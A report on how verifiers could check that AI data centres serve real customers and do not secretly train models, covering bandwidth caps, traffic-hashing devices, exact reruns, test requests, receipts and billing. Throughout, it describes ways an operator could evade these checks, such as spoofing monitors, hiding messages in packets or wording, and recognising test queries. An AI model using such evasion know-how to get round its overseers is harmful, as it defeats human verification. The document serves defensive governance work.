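AI companies already have a use for similar caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to slow the theft of model weights. A cap against theft has to cause much longer delays than a cap against training. Scher and Thiergart observe that a ten-hour transfer might make training impractical, but a thief could easily wait ten hours.

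### How faster chips narrow the gap

The 1-megabit cap reflects chips and software from 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate what a pod of 72 newer chips would need if each chip handled 10,000 tokens per second, about the highest rate in published tests. At two bytes per token, the pod would need about 11 megabits per second, which is 11 times the cap and slightly above the 1 to 10 megabits per second they propose as a default.

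Ordinary training would still need far more bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with a training step every ten seconds, would need on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. But 1.4 megabytes per second is only about a ninth of the 13.1 that Scher and Thiergart calculated for low-communication training. The margin may be wider, because newer chips also finish training steps sooner and would have to exchange changes more often.

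Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests a cap of about 100 kilobytes per second for each rack, based on the number of tokens Google processes. The calculation divides Google's tokens among all its AI chips, including those that don't serve models, so a rack that serves users all day would probably need more bandwidth.

All three estimates assume that tokens cross the boundary in compact form. If a pod put each output token in its own 200-byte message, the 8,000 tokens per second in Scher and Thiergart's example would use 1.6 megabytes per second, 13 times their cap. The operator would have to do that packaging at a gateway outside the pod.

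### A test on two servers

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the results of a small test. They used two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each server counted the bytes passing between them and reported the figures every 15 seconds.

When the researchers trained language models across both servers, traffic between them averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text serving used about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 1/100,000 of the traffic in the slowest training run. Image generation peaked near 700 kilobytes per second. Video generation used less than image generation because the chips took so long to compute each five-second clip. Except when the model was first loading, all the serving tests stayed below 1 megabyte per second, the cap the researchers chose for this equipment.

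But the servers weren't busy. In the text test, they received one request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words, or roughly 300 tokens per second in total. The researchers estimate that a busy pod produces 720,000 tokens per second. Image requests arrived at the same rate and still used up to 70% of the cap, so a full rack of modern chips generating images could easily exceed it. The test supports the claim that training and serving differ greatly, but its cap wouldn't suit a commercial rack.

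Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with the two servers combining their changes every 500 steps. This reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link carried almost no traffic between exchanges, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitoring program detected easily.

Average traffic was also a sign of training, in addition to the bursts. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take a little over 80 minutes. If the DiLoCo run lasted about as long, its traffic averaged about 20 megabytes per second, 20 times the cap of 1 megabyte per second. With a hard limit at that cap, the exchanges would take about 28 hours in the DiLoCo run and nearly four months in the ordinary one. The cap would therefore slow both runs, but low-communication training would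 avoid most of the delay.

The researchers call their monitor "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on machines that the operator controls. It also didn't cover every network connection. They tested only small models and a basic version of DiLoCo, and left out reinforcement learning and common serving techniques such as caching. A limiter in separate hardware would be harder to spoof, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype from programmable network processors.

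### Lucid Computing's looser cap

The design in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) combines a much looser bandwidth cap with other obstacles to training. Lucid builds verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

In this design, a pod is a rack of 72 GB200 chips that can exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Racks can't exchange data directly with one another. A router sends each request to a rack chosen at random. If the model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod does so and sends the result back as a new request.

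The design is meant to prevent operators from training models much larger than the ones they serve. Lucid Computing assumes that each rack serves a model with 6 trillion weights, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and that the operator secretly wants to train one with 60 trillion. Training takes more memory than serving because the chips must also store gradients and other working data. At 8 bytes per weight, the larger model would need 480 terabytes, but a rack has only 13.5 terabytes of its fastest memory. Each copy of the model would therefore need at least 36 racks, or 16 if the operator also used the racks' slower memory. DiLoCo wouldn't avoid this problem, because it normally requires each participant to hold a complete copy.

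With 16 racks per copy, the intermediate results for each token would have to cross 15 boundaries between racks on the way forward and 15 on the way back. Lucid Computing assumes that the operator can compress each result to about 8 kilobytes. Without a cap, the racks would process an average of 12,000 tokens per second each, so every rack would need:

12,000 tokens × 30 crossings × 8 kilobytes ≈ 2.9 gigabytes per second

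The cap allows 125 megabytes per second. Because the router picks racks at random, only about one message in 16 would reach a rack with the right part of the model, so the useful bandwidth would be:

125 megabytes per second ÷ 16 ≈ 7.8 megabytes per second

Dividing the bandwidth needed by the useful bandwidth gives a slowdown factor of about 370, which Lucid Computing rounds down to at least 350. Without a cap, about 440 racks could finish its example of a large training run in three months. With the cap and the router, 10,000 racks would need about four years.

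Random routing contributes a factor of 16 to this estimate. If the operator could choose which racks each router serves, the slowdown might be as little as 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that auditors control these assignments and periodically change them at random.

Nobody has built the design or tested it against an adversary. An AI research tool based on Claude produced the appendix that contains these calculations. The calculations use assumptions that favor an operator trying to cheat. The arithmetic is easy to check, but only experiments can show whether the assumptions cover everything an operator might do. Lucid Computing plans to build a prototype at a partner's cluster. According to its *AI Infra Field Guide*, the company's own test site is suitable for testing power, network and physical checks but has no network for large training runs.

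### Why the two caps differ a thousandfold

The cap in this design is 1,000 times higher than the one Scher and Thiergart suggest, mainly because it allows for much more demanding services. Lucid Computing calculates that a rack could process up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second, 11 times as many as the older pod. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second. Packaging and repeated transmissions raise this to 5 or 6 megabytes per second, and prompts full of images raise it to between 30 and 60. The cap is at least twice the highest of these figures.

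| Activity or cap | Pod | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text serving, Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | up to 85 KB/s |
| **Cap suggested by Scher and Thiergart** | 128 H100s | **125 KB/s** |
| Text serving, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 newer chips | about 1.4 MB/s |
| Text serving with packaging, Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | up to 6 MB/s |
| Low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 13.1 MB/s |
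| Serving with many images, Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 30–60 MB/s |
| **Cap suggested by Lucid Computing** | 72 GB200s | **125 MB/s** |
| Ordinary training, Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 131 GB/s |

Low-communication training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would need only about a tenth of the bandwidth the looser cap allows, so this cap alone wouldn't slow it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training over even slower links, at 100 megabits per second, would cost about three times as much as ordinary training.

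The looser design relies on a rack having too little memory to train a model, but models the size of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would fit. Training them would take between 3 and 11 terabytes, at 8 to 16 bytes per weight. Lucid Computing excludes such models from its estimate. It says the cap and the router would still prevent an operator from training them efficiently across many racks, but Scher and Thiergart's figure for low-communication training gives reason to doubt this.

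Separate caps for text and images would help. A cap of 10 megabytes per second on text-only racks would still allow the highest text estimate in the table, and it would raise the estimated slowdown for the 60-trillion-weight model from 370 to about 4,600 times. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Dividing the hardware this way would only work if the operator could predict how many racks it needed for each kind of request.

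### What the restrictions would cost honest operators

A bandwidth cap requires the operator to keep all of a service's heavy internal traffic inside one pod. This is easy if the model fits in a rack, but DeepSeek spread its service over 18 servers, which exchanged up to 10 megabytes for every token. The verifier would have to include all 18 in one pod or make the operator redesign the service. Services that run prefill and decode in separate racks would have the same problem.

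Random routing may reduce serving efficiency more than the cap does, especially for coding agents, because it would rarely send a request to the rack that stores the results from earlier in the conversation. In the *TraceLab* records, those results covered about 96% of the input tokens, so without them the chips would have to process about 25 times as many input tokens.

Copying the stored results between racks would also be slow. For DeepSeek-V3, they take up about 70 kilobytes per token, or 4.8 gigabytes for a request of 68,000 tokens. Sending that much would occupy a rack's entire 1-gigabit link for 38 seconds. Lucid Computing includes the resent text when it calculates the cap. It says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

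### Training that fits under a cap

Reinforcement learning could continue under a cap, with the pods generating attempts at tasks for a trainer elsewhere. But the pods regularly need new weights, and a tight cap would delay their delivery. Sending a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, at 671 gigabytes, would take about 62 days at 1 megabit per second but only 90 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the operator could shrink the transfer a hundredfold by sending only the changes to the weights, those times would fall to 15 hours and less than a minute. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would do little to hinder reinforcement learning.

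Clymer doubts that even tight bandwidth caps would slow training much, partly because developers can often wait longer between updates without harming the results. He thinks verifiers would need at least one stronger measure, such as proof that declared serving accounts for over 95% of the computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question to future research. Scher and Thiergart note that caps would also leave most of the work unaffected if developers came to spend most of their training budget on generating synthetic data.

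Bandwidth limits also don't stop a pod from training a small model, because it can do so without sending anything out. At the training speed reported for GB300 chips, a rack of 72 could perform 10^24 operations in about 130 days, but would need about 36 years to reach 10^26. Isolating racks from one another would therefore be very effective under an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but much less effective under a 2025 treaty proposal, cited by Rahman, that would ban training above 10^24.

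Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known facilities doesn't necessarily become less effective when a violation takes fewer chips, because the verifier monitors each chip individually. Caps on pods are an exception, since they stop working once a single pod is enough for a violation. The verifier could require smaller pods, but these might not be able to serve the largest models. Clymer adds that even if developers couldn't complete a large training run, they could keep improving their methods by running many small experiments, each in its own rack.

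Training methods are also likely to need less bandwidth over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of Decoupled DiLoCo, a newer version of DiLoCo, that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and produced a model of similar quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which introduced the method, also reports simulations in which it needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training.

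Researchers disagree about how far this trend can go. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that low-communication methods already allow training runs whose bandwidth looks like that of non-AI work. The two-server test suggests that basic DiLoCo is still easy to distinguish from text serving, but the test was run at a very small scale. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between the bandwidth needed to send gradients and tokens. Clymer sees no fundamental reason why training should need more communication than inference, and warns that powerful AI systems might quickly find methods that need less.

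The parties to an agreement would have to review the cap regularly, because faster chips increase the bandwidth that legitimate services need and better training methods reduce the bandwidth that a secret training run needs. If a secret run came to need no more bandwidth than legitimate services do, no cap could block training without slowing those services.

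## Checking that the traffic carries real requests and answers

A meter or a bandwidth cap cannot distinguish an answer to a customer from noise of the same size. That requires examining the content, but letting the verifier read it would expose private conversations. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would let a verifier check the exact content of a site's traffic without seeing it.

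### One answer's path through the device

The device sits just behind the site's front-end gateway, where traffic is readable. Suppose a customer asks a question and the model writes a 120-token answer, which the server sends in 120 small packets. The packets pass through the device before the gateway encrypts them and sends them out of the building.

The device first removes places where the operator could hide a message. The sender can choose some values in a packet's header, such as port numbers, and the gaps between packets could also carry a code. The device overwrites those values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values have to be random for security reasons. The device produces these by combining random numbers from each side's equipment, so that neither side can choose the result.

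The device then computes the fingerprint, a 256-bit hash that depends on every byte of the content. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the text, and the operator can't later find a different text with the same hash. If each hash covers 150 packets, the first one covers this whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the next. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the operator can confirm this using optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber.

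The operator stores the original prompts and answers, and records which hash covers which text. Later, the verifier picks a hash at random. The operator looks up the two conversations that hash covers and sends them to a facility that both sides trust. Machines there run the declared model on both prompts, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the old one, the operator has shown that the declared model produces the text that left the site. The verifier learns only whether the hashes match.

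The device also hashes incoming traffic. An operator that relayed answers from another site would therefore have to explain the copies that came in.

### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has about a 96% chance of finding misreporting of 0.1% of records. For the same chance, the verifier would need about 320 checks if 1% of records were misreported, and about 32,000 if 0.01% were. A large site needs no more checks than a small one, as long as both have far more records than the verifier checks.

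The operator must not know in advance which records the verifier will choose. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to ensure this in a market where strangers rent out their chips. The system decides whether to audit a job by combining the hash of the job's receipt with a random number that becomes public only after the deadline for logging receipts. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the auditor can't secretly favor or target anyone.

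Rerunning the sample takes little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* estimates 3.8 × 10^18 operations for 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. One H100 running at the speed Meta's chips achieved in training would finish in under three hours. But consecutive packets on a busy link may belong to different conversations. If each hash covered 100 packets from 100 conversations, the facility would have to rerun all 100 answers to check one hash, and 3,200 checks would take one chip 11 days. Hashing fewer packets at a time reduces this work but produces more hashes to store.

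For a site with 100,000 chips that sends one token per message, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes if the device hashed every packet separately. The operator would also have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of original data, on disks that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. These estimates are deliberately high. If the operator stored only the text of the answers and rebuilt the packaging when needed, a year of answers would take up about 25 petabytes.

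The estimate treats prompts as negligible, which doesn't hold for coding agents. If each chip produced 100 output tokens per second with the proportions in the *TraceLab* records, a year of prompts would add about 370 petabytes. Storing repeated text only once would remove most of that.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the price of disks. The verifier never reads the conversations, but the operator must keep a copy of everything its customers write for as long as the agreement requires, even if it would otherwise delete the text. Frequent sampling would help. If the verifier drew its sample every week and the operator could then delete the rest, only about 24 petabytes would be in storage at any time, but nobody could reexamine older records if a suspicion arose later.

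The device is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link. Cankaya and colleagues note that the main components already exist, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The main open weakness they name is that an operator could still hide some information in the model's outputs through small variations in wording.

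The facility for rerunning requests doesn't exist yet either. It would have to hold both the operator's model and its customers' text. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters among the things states would still have to build.

The sampling formula applies only to false records. A training run whose results stay inside the building creates no records, so the verifier would still need to work out how many chips it took to produce the confirmed answers.

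### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

An exact hash check fails if a rerun changes even one letter of the answer. Yet a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to always choose the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times under those settings and gave 80 different answers.

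The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. But if the chip added the two 4s first and then added the 8 to 1,000, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up very long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

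One solution is to accept small differences and measure them. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The verifier feeds the recorded answer through its own copy of the model and compares each token with the one that copy would have chosen. If the operator is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly and the remaining differences are small. Within 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly when an operator had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. It was less sensitive when the two sides had different chips, and for one model it couldn't reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words.

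Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded token scores with those of a high-precision reference model. When the researchers substituted the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 for the 70-billion-weight version, their method flagged 42% to 99% of requests, depending on the type of question. They estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000. If an operator used the small model for 10% of its answers, checking about 75 requests would expose the substitution with 96% probability, even at the 42% detection rate.

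The other solution is to make reruns exact. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests the chip processes together. In 1,000 runs, it produced the same answer every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this method reduces the chips' output by about 61.5%, while *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports a reduction of about 20%. The higher figure is for a first version of the software, which may explain the gap.

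*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that operators may not have to slow their chips at all. Most ordinary serving software already gives identical results when the conditions are identical, so the operator only has to record the conditions:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

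The operator also has to record the random seed if the model chooses randomly among likely tokens. The facility doesn't need the same chips. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and in one test all 71 million intermediate values matched. So far, the program has reproduced only a small model with 4 billion weights, and it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models. A few models run on software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can't be reproduced from any record of conditions.

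Later tests suggest that exact reruns are possible but that operators can't take them for granted. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that are meant to give repeatable results. With one Google model, every version of these modes tested produced some mismatches, for example when the program reused stored results from an earlier request. The paper's own program produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. On an H200 chip, it was faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

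Other researchers have made the calculation repeatable in different ways. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch of requests fixed, and repeated runs agreed completely. With a standard batching method, agreement in one test fell to 22% when the chips processed eight requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the chips run normally but rechecks the tokens in a fixed arrangement before sending them to the user. Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, although DeepSeek has built repeatable calculation into its large V4 model and reports little loss of speed.

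Software that gives the same answer regardless of batch size removes one way to detect undeclared requests. With ordinary software, the rounding errors in an answer depend on how many requests the chips processed together, so an operator that slipped undeclared requests into a batch would risk a mismatch when the facility reran the declared ones.

### The right model is not proof of a real client

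A successful rerun shows that the declared model produces the recorded answer to the recorded prompt. It doesn't show who sent the prompt, because the calculation uses the text, the weights and the random seed, but nothing about the client. If a customer in Nairobi and a script run by the operator send the same prompt with the same seed, the two answers will be identical and both will pass the check.

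To find out whether the clients are real outside users, the verifier needs evidence that the operator can't create by itself. This evidence could come from requests that the verifier sends, customers' receipts or billing records.

### Requests from the verifier

The verifier can open ordinary accounts with the service and send its own requests, which it knows are real. If the operator can't produce matching records from the site, either the log is incomplete or another site answered. Matching records are useful evidence that the site answers outside clients, but the site could produce them even if all its other traffic were simulated.

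Such tests raise few privacy concerns, because the verifier writes the prompts itself. They are also cheap. Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 test requests a day, which would cost less than $100 a day at 6,000 tokens per request and a few dollars per million tokens. In their system, the auditor reveals itself only after receiving an answer, and the company then has to prove that it used the declared model. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the company has to produce so few proofs that the system slows the service by no more than about 1%.

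The greatest weakness of test questions is that the operator may recognize them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could spot specially written questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) raises the same problem for standard benchmark questions. According to *KBF* (2026), test questions should therefore resemble ordinary requests and be easy to replace.

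Ordinary-looking questions may not be enough, because an operator that simulates its other customers can recognize every outside request and use the declared model only for those. Guo and colleagues assume that the company can't distinguish the auditor from its other customers, which is reasonable for a busy commercial service but not for such an operator.

Sampling from the hashed log avoids this problem because the verifier chooses records after the answers have left the site. The sample includes the simulated users' traffic, so the operator can't prepare only the records it expects the verifier to see. So the log is better for checking the model, while the verifier's own requests are better for checking that the log is complete and that the site accepts outside clients.

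### Receipts from customers

A customer could also confirm its own requests. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the client signs each request with a digital key, and the company running the model returns a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. The verifier could match this receipt to the site's records without learning what the customer wrote. This would require a separate hash for each answer, because one hash from the device may cover packets from several customers.

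The signature shows only that someone with the key agreed to the transaction. Lin and Zhang point out that anyone can create new keys at will, so an identity has no value in itself. An operator could give every simulated user a key and produce valid receipts for all of them. Receipts are useful as evidence only if the verifier can link the keys to something scarce, such as real people or established companies.

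*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a digital credential that could link keys to people. Its holder can prove to a service that they are a real person who hasn't used that credential there before, without revealing who they are. If an agreement counted at most 100,000 output tokens per person per day, a site with 16,384 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second would need about 28 million credentials to account for its output.

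Such a limit would make simulated users much harder to invent, but a state that issues the credentials could still issue false ones or use those of its citizens. The scheme also works better for chatbots than for business customers, whose agents can use far more tokens than a person could read. For those customers, the verifier would have to rely on known companies. An independent auditor could ask the customers named in a random sample of records whether they sent the requests. If 10% of the records came from invented customers, a sample of 31 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such record. The auditor would still have to recognize that the customer was invented, and a front company with a real office might confirm every request.

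Tracing customers costs more than rerunning records because people have to do it, and it intrudes more on privacy. Even if the auditor never sees the text, it learns who uses the service and when. Some honest customers would refuse to answer or would have deleted their receipts, so a missing confirmation would be weak evidence of deception. One advantage is that the operator can't tell in advance which customers the auditor will contact.

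### Billing records

Bills are the cheapest of these sources because companies already keep them. They reveal less than conversations do, but still show who buys from whom. The verifier can examine them after the fact, so there is no live test for the operator to recognize, but the operator has plenty of time to forge them.

Researchers have tried to make bills harder to falsify, mainly to protect customers from overcharging. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which each party that handles a request signs a record of it, and an auditor matches the records to the charges one by one. The auditor can then catch a company that charges for the same request twice or leaves one out. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted deceptions in a test.

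But Du and colleagues assume that the customer is honest and that the companies in between may not be. Under a treaty, the operator may have invented the customer and could sign every record and pay every bill in the customer's name, so the records and bills would match. Bills also don't cover free services or an operator's use of its own models.

Billing records are therefore most useful for finding customers whom the verifier can check independently. The verifier can then compare those customers' own accounts and receipts with the site's records.
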